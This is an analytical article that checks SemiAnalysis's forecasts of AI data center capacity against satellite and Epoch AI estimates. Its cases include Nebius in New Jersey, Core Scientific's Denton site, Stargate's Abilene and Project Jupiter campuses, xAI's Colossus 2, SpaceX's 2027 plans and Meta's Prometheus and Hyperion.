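The cloud company Nebius is the tenant of a planned 300 MW campus in New Jersey. The builder, DataOne, had never built a data center in the United States. In March 2025 it aimed to deliver the first 50 MW in four months, using prefabricated parts. Knuhtsen and colleagues reconstructed what happened from the companies' statements and from satellite images:

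| Date | Promised in March 2025 | Delivered, as SemiAnalysis estimates |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 25 MW | none |
| September 2025 | 50 MW | none |
| October 2025 | – | 25 MW |
| End of 2025 | 100 MW | about 25 MW |
| January or February 2026 | – | 50 MW |

The shell went up quickly, but installing the electrical and cooling equipment took much longer. Late deliveries from suppliers caused a two-month delay. In September a DataOne executive still described the 50 MW building as almost ready, but the chillers for its second half were not all in place on December 15. At the end of the year Nebius had about a quarter of the promised capacity.

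Although the project badly missed the developer's schedule, SemiAnalysis congratulates both companies, because 10 or 11 months is very fast for a data center. The case also shows why it is hard to predict a building's opening date from its shell.

### Core Scientific in Denton

Core Scientific builds and runs data centers for CoreWeave, including one in Denton, Texas. In late 2024 it planned to start delivering capacity to CoreWeave by mid-2025. Early in 2025 it reported permit problems and a redesign for Nvidia's GB200 chips, and promised 250 MW across its CoreWeave sites by the end of the year. In the summer it blamed further delays on weather and construction. SemiAnalysis suspects that an exploding transformer also contributed.

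On October 29, 2025, a satellite image of Denton showed several buildings with no chillers. SemiAnalysis concluded that Core Scientific would miss the 250 MW target and says it warned its clients before CoreWeave's next results. CoreWeave then cut its revenue forecast for the year because it could not get data centers fast enough, as Golding (2025) describes in *What if the data centres are real, but the delivery dates are fake?*

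This is better evidence of forecasting skill than the Nebius case, because SemiAnalysis gave its warning before the bad news and CoreWeave's own forecast confirmed the problem. But the warning came only two months before the deadline, which could no longer be met because the roofs still had no cooling. SemiAnalysis's skill was in checking the site when investors were relying on the company's guidance.

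### Checking the 2024 forecast

A longer-range test is SemiAnalysis's March 2024 prediction that AI data centers in the United States would need more than 28 GW by 2026. The company has since called its projections very accurate.

Goldman's figures give a rough check. They put new US capacity of every kind at 6.4 GW in 2024, 8.5 GW in 2025 and about 13.7 GW in 2026, a total of 28.6 GW. AI could have 28 GW of capacity by the end of 2026 only if it used nearly all of this new capacity or displaced other computing in older buildings.

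If the forecast meant electricity actually used, it looks too high. Goldman expects all US data centers to draw 41 GW in 2026, so the forecast would leave only 13 GW for everything except AI. On the same assumptions, US data centers were drawing about 21 GW at the end of 2023, when AI was a small part of the load.

The consultancy Gartner gives a lower figure for AI as well. FXStreet's *148 gigawatts announced, 12 running* (2026) cites Gartner's estimate that AI servers account for 31% of the world's data center power use in 2026. That is 32 or 41 GW worldwide, depending on which of the article's two totals, 104 or 132 GW, applies to that year. A US figure of 28 GW would be 87% or 68% of the worldwide amount. SemiAnalysis was right about an enormous increase, and predicted it early, but "very accurate" is a generous description.

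### Fifty gigawatts in 2027

The firm's forecast for 2027 is far more ambitious. In *Datacenters 2027*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) expect the world to add more than 50 GW that year, about as much as the capacity of all the data centers that existed at the end of 2024. They count 60 GW under construction. More than 24 GW of this is at 40 campuses that are at an advanced stage and due in 2027. Most of these campuses are over half finished, with cooling and electrical equipment already outside.

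According to SemiAnalysis, Brad Gerstner, founder of the investment firm Altimeter, said on the *All-In* podcast that SemiAnalysis's forecast of 43 GW was too aggressive and that he had a "hunch" the true figure would be about 25 GW. The 43 GW figure may be from an older version of the forecast or a narrower measure.

The 40 campuses are a strong reply to Gerstner. If they open on time, the world will nearly reach his figure even without the hundreds of other sites that SemiAnalysis says are also well advanced. In Goldman's data, 72% of capacity has historically arrived on time. At that rate, the 40 campuses would still supply 17 GW. SemiAnalysis has also published pictures of the campuses, so outsiders can check them.

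They are weaker support for 50 GW, because more than half of that has to come from elsewhere. The figure of 60 GW under construction is plausible. MSCI's *The data center boom* (2025) counted over 47 GW worldwide ten months earlier, and JLL's *Data center demand exceeds expectations as H1 2026 absorption hits record 25 GW* (2026) gives 66 GW, though definitions vary. But to add 50 GW in 2027, builders would have to finish at least five sixths of the 60 GW by the end of that year, or start new sites and complete them in little more than 12 months.

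Goldman's forecast for the United States may agree with SemiAnalysis's. Patel told a conference on October 23 that about 35 GW of the 2027 total would be American, according to 李's *SemiAnalysis创始人深度解析*. Goldman's figure is 36.3 GW. Goldman calls this scheduled capacity, but its 2026 figure from the same series matches its total after allowing for delays, so the 2027 figure probably allows for them too. If it doesn't, Goldman's assumption that only half of such capacity arrives on time would cut it to about 18 GW, and Gerstner's guess would look much more plausible.

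Signed leases are further evidence of demand, though their total value is unclear. The subtitle of *Datacenters 2027* gives $1.3 trillion of leases signed in 2026, while the text gives slightly under $1 trillion of "binding / non-cancellable" leases. The larger figure may include leases that tenants can still cancel. The smaller one is the safer guide to what developers will build, because tenants have to pay for leases they can't cancel.

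Equipment is the most obvious constraint. The brokerage Bernstein estimates, according to the Tribune, that high-voltage transformers and switchgear take 80 to 100 weeks to arrive. To receive them by the end of 2027, a developer would have had to order by January 2026 if they take 100 weeks, or by June 2026 if they take 80. SemiAnalysis replies that the large operators reserve equipment before construction starts, and that some buy from Chinese manufacturers. Labor is harder to reserve, and Goldman names labor and supply chains as the most common causes of delay.

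Chips could also run short. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think memory and processors may replace buildings and power as the main bottleneck in 2027–28. Data centers could then open on schedule but stand partly empty, so the forecast of data center capacity would be right even though computing power grew less than expected.

Finance may be the greatest risk to the forecast. Patel said in October that companies other than the hyperscalers account for nearly half of the construction, and that they struggle to borrow unless a hyperscaler commits to buying the capacity. Some were paying close to 15% interest. So the developers most likely to be late are a large part of the market. FXStreet notes that these developers pay interest from the start of construction and usually earn nothing until the power is on, so a delay can leave them without the money to finish.

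## Which Stargate, xAI and Meta sites are on schedule?

Outsiders can already check the largest sites individually, though national totals for 2026 will take months to settle. Abilene is almost finished, a few months later than Epoch AI projected. Project Jupiter in New Mexico is late, and SemiAnalysis has revised its estimate of the delay. Colossus 2 has passed a gigawatt, though it probably wasn't the first site to do so. Meta's Prometheus has grown more slowly than Epoch AI expected, and Hyperion should be complete in 2028.

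| Site | Plan or promise | SemiAnalysis's judgment | Evidence in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW of facility power | built (October 2026) | 824 MW of IT power, 618 MW of it confirmed |
| Shackelford County, Texas | first building in late 2026 | opening "imminently" (September 2026) | – |
| Project Jupiter, New Mexico | late 2026, then first half of 2027 | first power in 2029 (June 2026); first gas in April or May 2027 (September 2026) | buildings without power |
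| Colossus 2, Memphis | – | first gigawatt data center (September 2025) | 1,246 MW of IT power |
| SpaceX, all sites | 6–8 GW added in 2027, then about 13 GW | about 10 GW by the end of 2027 (August 2026) | 3.6 GW under construction, by SemiAnalysis's count |
| Prometheus, Ohio | – | behind xAI by the third quarter of 2025 | 676 MW of IT power |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | – | gas for its power plants in February 2028 | 1,632 MW of IT power projected for 2028 |

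### Abilene and Shackelford

Stargate is the $500 billion building program of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. In April, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) described active development at all seven US Stargate sites, which should together exceed 9 GW of facility power by 2029. Only the Abilene campus was running. Crusoe built it, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them.

In October Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues pointed to Abilene as proof that "gigantic sites are simply getting built, and many are on time". Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the campus at 824 MW of IT power on November 1. That looks well short of the planned 1.2 GW until it is converted to facility power:

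824 MW × 1.2 to 1.4 = 989 to 1,154 MW

Epoch AI's own figures for Abilene imply a slightly higher ratio, about 1.46, which gives 1.2 GW. So the 824 MW of IT power covers the entire eight-building campus.

On September 10, Oracle executive Clay Magouyrk told investors that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW, but he gave no date for the other two. Epoch AI estimates that those two were running by November 1. It reasons that Building 8 looked in March roughly as Building 3 had the previous September, and that Building 3 then needed about seven months. But the same timeline has Building 3 starting in late May, eight months later. At that pace, Building 8 would have started in late November.

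The Abilene campus is a few months behind Epoch AI's projections. In late 2025, Epoch AI expected it to pass 1 GW of facility power in July 2026, and in April Epoch AI projected completion by the end of September. With six buildings, the site had about 0.9 GW. SemiAnalysis is right that Abilene got built, but calling it "on time" is generous. The campus is also smaller than OpenAI once intended, because OpenAI dropped an expansion to 2.1 GW. Microsoft took over the adjacent 900 MW site.

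The off-grid campus in neighboring Shackelford County will have 1.4 GW of IT power. On September 10, Holbrook and colleagues wrote that OpenAI would "imminently" start operations there. But the developer, Vantage, had promised only to hand over the first of ten buildings in late 2026, and a tenant still has work to do after a handover.

The satellite evidence barely allows for the earlier date. Workers were still roofing the first building on April 14. Epoch AI normally assumes 150 days between a finished roof and first operation, so the building could have opened on September 11 at the earliest. It is unclear whether it had opened by early December. At an average of 140 MW per building, opening it would bring only a tenth of the campus into use.

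The other four Stargate sites were at earlier stages in April. In Milam County, Texas, the first building had a steel frame and was due by October, according to regulatory filings. The Wisconsin and Michigan campuses had foundations under way, and Epoch AI projected that both, along with Milam County, would be complete in late 2028. The Lordstown, Ohio, site had only some cleared land.

### Project Jupiter's turbines and pipeline

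SemiAnalysis's most detailed public forecast of a delay is about Project Jupiter, a campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico. STACK Infrastructure is developing the campus for Oracle, and OpenAI will use it. Operations were originally due to start in late 2026.

The developers planned to run the site on gas turbines in two separate power plants, East and West. In November 2025 they applied for an air permit for each, with emissions just below the federal threshold of 250 tons a year. Knuhtsen and colleagues give the figures for nitrogen oxides:

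| Plant | Potential emissions | Requested cap | Cap as a share of potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | 521 tons | 248.90 tons | 48% |
| West | 388 tons | 249.97 tons | 64% |

The cap would therefore have limited the East plant to less than half of its potential emissions in any year, although a data center needs power around the clock. New Mexico's Environment Department considered the caps unenforceable because they were so close to the threshold. The applicant lowered both to 245 tons, and in January the department accepted the applications as complete. It then received about 7,155 public comments. In March it ordered a hearing and postponed its target decision date from April to July.

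The developers had not secured the turbines either. The West application left the choice between two models open, "depending on availability for purchase". On April 27 they withdrew both applications and switched to Bloom Energy fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons a year.

The fuel cells also need gas, and the only planned supply is a new pipeline called Green Chile. The pipeline company Transwestern had agreed to open it by August 15, 2026, and in January it asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) for fast-track approval. In March the state's land office refused to let the pipeline cross state land. In April FERC's own staff objected because the state's historic preservation office had not signed off. Transwestern missed the deadline to resolve the objection, and on May 15 FERC opened a full review.

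SemiAnalysis then moved its estimate for first power to 2029. Oracle had told investors on June 10 that it would deliver the site to its customer in the first half of 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues replied that neither FERC's records nor their own construction estimates supported that date.

### From 2029 back to 2027

Twelve weeks later, Holbrook and colleagues estimated that gas would arrive in April or May 2027 and that the plant would reach its full 2.45 GW in mid-2028. First gas and first power are different milestones, but full output in mid-2028 would rule out first power in 2029. The new estimate also put first gas within the period Oracle had promised.

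SemiAnalysis doesn't explain the change, but the most likely reason is the federal review. On August 14 Transwestern filed a new opening date of February 1, 2027. Holbrook and colleagues noted that the federal authorities were moving unusually fast, but still thought February was too early because it required a FERC order by about November 10. FERC had never issued a comparable certificate so quickly. Among the 33 similar projects they tracked, it had approved none before the public comment period closed.

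Another of their examples, a 13-mile gas line in Louisiana, supports this caution. It will take 19 months from federal filing to opening, while Transwestern's new date allows about 12 months for Green Chile, after a refused route and a failed attempt at fast-track approval.

The air permit has since become at least as serious a problem. In late August the New Mexico Supreme Court stayed the permit proceeding and halted the use of a new well for construction water, Willis (2026) reported in *New Mexico Supreme Court puts Project Jupiter air proceeding, emergency well authorization*. On September 17 the court unanimously lifted the stay on the permit and denied an environmental group's challenge, Salas (2026) reported in *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit*.

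That allowed the process to resume, but the state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, then called FERC's review of the pipeline "inadequate", according to Bowling (2026), in *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission’s review*. Searchlight New Mexico's *Environment Department emails raise questions about Project Jupiter emissions* (2026) reported that state staff had seen some estimates of pollutant concentrations double in recent modeling of the fuel cell plant. In early November the state and the developers together asked to postpone the public hearing, according to Gentin (2026), in *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter*. It was the first time the developers had asked for more time, and the finished buildings still had no power.

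The request came less than three weeks before November 23, the regulator's deadline for a decision. It is unclear whether the regulator has since ruled, or whether FERC has approved the pipeline. If the permit is delayed far into 2027, the gas could arrive before the plant is permitted to use it.

The fuel cells also pose a technical risk because they need supercapacitors to cope with sudden changes in load. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a plant of this size would need about 1.6 GW of supercapacitors, but the largest precedent they cite is 58 MW.

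SemiAnalysis deserves credit for predicting the delay, since the site has missed both its original schedule and the pipeline's August date. The 2029 estimate was much less successful, because SemiAnalysis abandoned it within three months. In October, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues still listed the site among the delays they had "successfully called out", without mentioning that they had changed their estimate of the delay's length.

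SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI also disagree about the size of the campus. SemiAnalysis gives 1.3 GW of IT power, while Epoch AI projects 1.75 GW in 2028. Epoch AI's figure multiplied by 1.4 is 2.45 GW, exactly the planned capacity of the fuel cells, so Epoch AI may have calculated IT power by dividing that capacity by 1.4. If it did, its figure would be too high if some of the fuel cells are spares.

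### Was Colossus 2 the first gigawatt data center?

In September 2025 Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues called Colossus 2 the "First Gigawatt Datacenter In The World" in the title of their article. This was a forecast, since the site then had cooling for only about 200 MW. In *Elon Is Doing It Again*, Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026) still cite the forecast as part of SemiAnalysis's "pioneering track record" on Musk's sites.

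Epoch AI's estimates show how the site grew. The facility power below assumes a ratio of 1.4, its default for companies other than hyperscalers.

| Date | IT power | Facility power |
|---|---|---|
| October 19, 2025 | 239 MW | 335 MW |
| January 13, 2026 | 239 MW | 335 MW |
| April 6, 2026 | 490 MW | 686 MW |
| June 15, 2026 | 946 MW | 1,324 MW |
| later in November 2026 | 1,246 MW | 1,744 MW |

Colossus 2 therefore passed 1 GW of facility power between April and June, but it did not appear above 1 GW of IT power until November. At the start of November, Epoch AI put Amazon's New Carlisle campus for Anthropic at 1,037 MW of IT power and Colossus 2 at 946 MW. The gap is too small to be conclusive, but it makes New Carlisle more likely to have reached 1 GW of IT power first.

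It is less certain which site first reached a gigawatt of facility power. In late 2025 Epoch AI expected New Carlisle to reach a gigawatt in January 2026 and Colossus 2 in February. Colossus 2 was at least two months late, so it could have been first only if New Carlisle reached a gigawatt even later. SemiAnalysis's video ranking had also put Google's linked campuses ahead of both.

The article was probably wrong to say "first", but it was right about xAI's speed and, if anything, too cautious about power. It cited Solaris, which rents turbines to xAI, as expecting more than 1.1 GW to be running for xAI by the second quarter of 2027. The Southaven plant alone had 69 turbines and more than 1.2 GW by July 2026, according to *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026).

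The same 2025 article predicted that xAI's data center capacity for a single training cluster would surpass Meta's and Anthropic's by the third quarter of 2025. It was published with only two weeks of that quarter left. The first cluster at Colossus 2 apparently started after the quarter ended, but this doesn't refute the forecast, which was about buildings ready for chips, not chips in use.

The comparison with Anthropic is more doubtful. If New Carlisle was on course for a gigawatt of facility power in January, it probably already had well over Colossus 2's 200 MW in September. SemiAnalysis may have been adding the roughly 300 MW at Colossus 1, or counting only part of New Carlisle as a single cluster. By late 2026 Colossus 2 was clearly ahead of Meta's largest site and less clearly ahead of Anthropic's. Anthropic had by then become one of Colossus 2's users.

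### SpaceX's plan for 2027

On SpaceX's first earnings call, Musk said the company would "conservatively" add 6–8 GW in 2027 and might add more than 10 GW. In August, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues judged this realistic and forecast a total of about 2 GW by the end of 2026 and about 10 GW by the end of 2027. Some of their wording suggests 10 GW of new capacity in 2027 alone, but the calculations here use the lower reading, a total of about 10 GW.

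The forecast for 2026 looks slightly too high if it refers to IT power. Colossus 1 has about 300 MW and Epoch AI puts Colossus 2 at 1,246 MW, for a total of about 1.55 GW. SpaceX would have to add another 450 MW in little more than a month to meet the forecast. If the forecast refers to facility power, the two sites have already reached it, at about 2.2 GW.

Going from 1.55 to 10 GW in the following 13 months is far harder:

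(10 − 1.55 GW) ÷ 13 months = 650 MW a month

Colossus 2 grew fastest between January and June 2026, when it added about 140 MW a month. SpaceX would have to build more than four times as fast for over a year.

In November, Knuhtsen and colleagues reported that SpaceX had raised its target to about 13 GW. They counted 3.6 GW under construction and had identified more than 9 GW of capacity, including data centers at Starbase, the company's rocket campus in Texas. The construction is progress for a plan that many had dismissed in August, but together with the capacity already running, it would bring SpaceX to only about 5 GW. The rest would have to come from buildings that no one has started.

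Such late starts could work only if SpaceX builds as fast as SemiAnalysis expects. MiniHard, a new building at Colossus 2, began to go up in March 2026, and SemiAnalysis expected it to reach 450–500 MW in about five months. Epoch AI's estimate for the whole site did not exceed 946 MW until November, when it rose by 300 MW. If that increase came from MiniHard, the building took about eight months to deliver part of its capacity. This is still extremely fast, but the equipment again took longer than the shell.

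Musk's data centers are also short of power. Knuhtsen and colleagues count more than 8 GW of power under Musk's control, against more than 9 GW of data centers, and note that SpaceX often finds the power for a site while it is already building. If the 9 GW is IT power, the shortfall is much larger, because at a ratio of 1.4 the data centers would need 12.6 GW, not counting spare generators.

SpaceX would also need $300–500 billion in 2027, at about $50 billion per gigawatt. SemiAnalysis expects Amazon's cloud business and Google, which are far more profitable, to each spend about as much. It thinks the chipmaker Nvidia will provide some of the financing and high rents will pay back the cost in less than a year. However, Anthropic and Google can cancel their SpaceX contracts with 90 days' notice, which makes the contracts easy to sign but gives lenders little assurance that the rents will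 last.

### Prometheus and Hyperion

Later in November, Epoch AI put Prometheus, Meta's campus in Ohio, at 676 MW of IT power, fourth among the sites it tracks. Epoch AI normally uses a ratio of facility power to IT power of 1.2 for hyperscalers, which gives about 810 MW of facility power. A ratio of 1.4 would give about 950 MW. A year earlier, Epoch AI had expected the campus to pass 1 GW in May 2026. Prometheus is therefore at least six months behind that projection, a longer delay than at Abilene.

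Hyperion, in Louisiana, is larger and due later. Epoch AI projects 1,632 MW of IT power there in 2028. Unlike Shackelford or Project Jupiter, the campus will get its electricity over the grid, from new gas plants built by the utility Entergy. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, Meta is paying the full cost of building and running its dedicated plant.

This spares Meta from having to run an isolated power system, but it must still wait for gas. The new plants depend on the 13-mile gas line that takes 19 months, which Holbrook and colleagues expect to open in February 2028. If it opens then, Entergy will have ten months to bring the plants to full output by the end of 2028, as Epoch AI projects. A delay as long as Green Chile's would use up more than half of that time.
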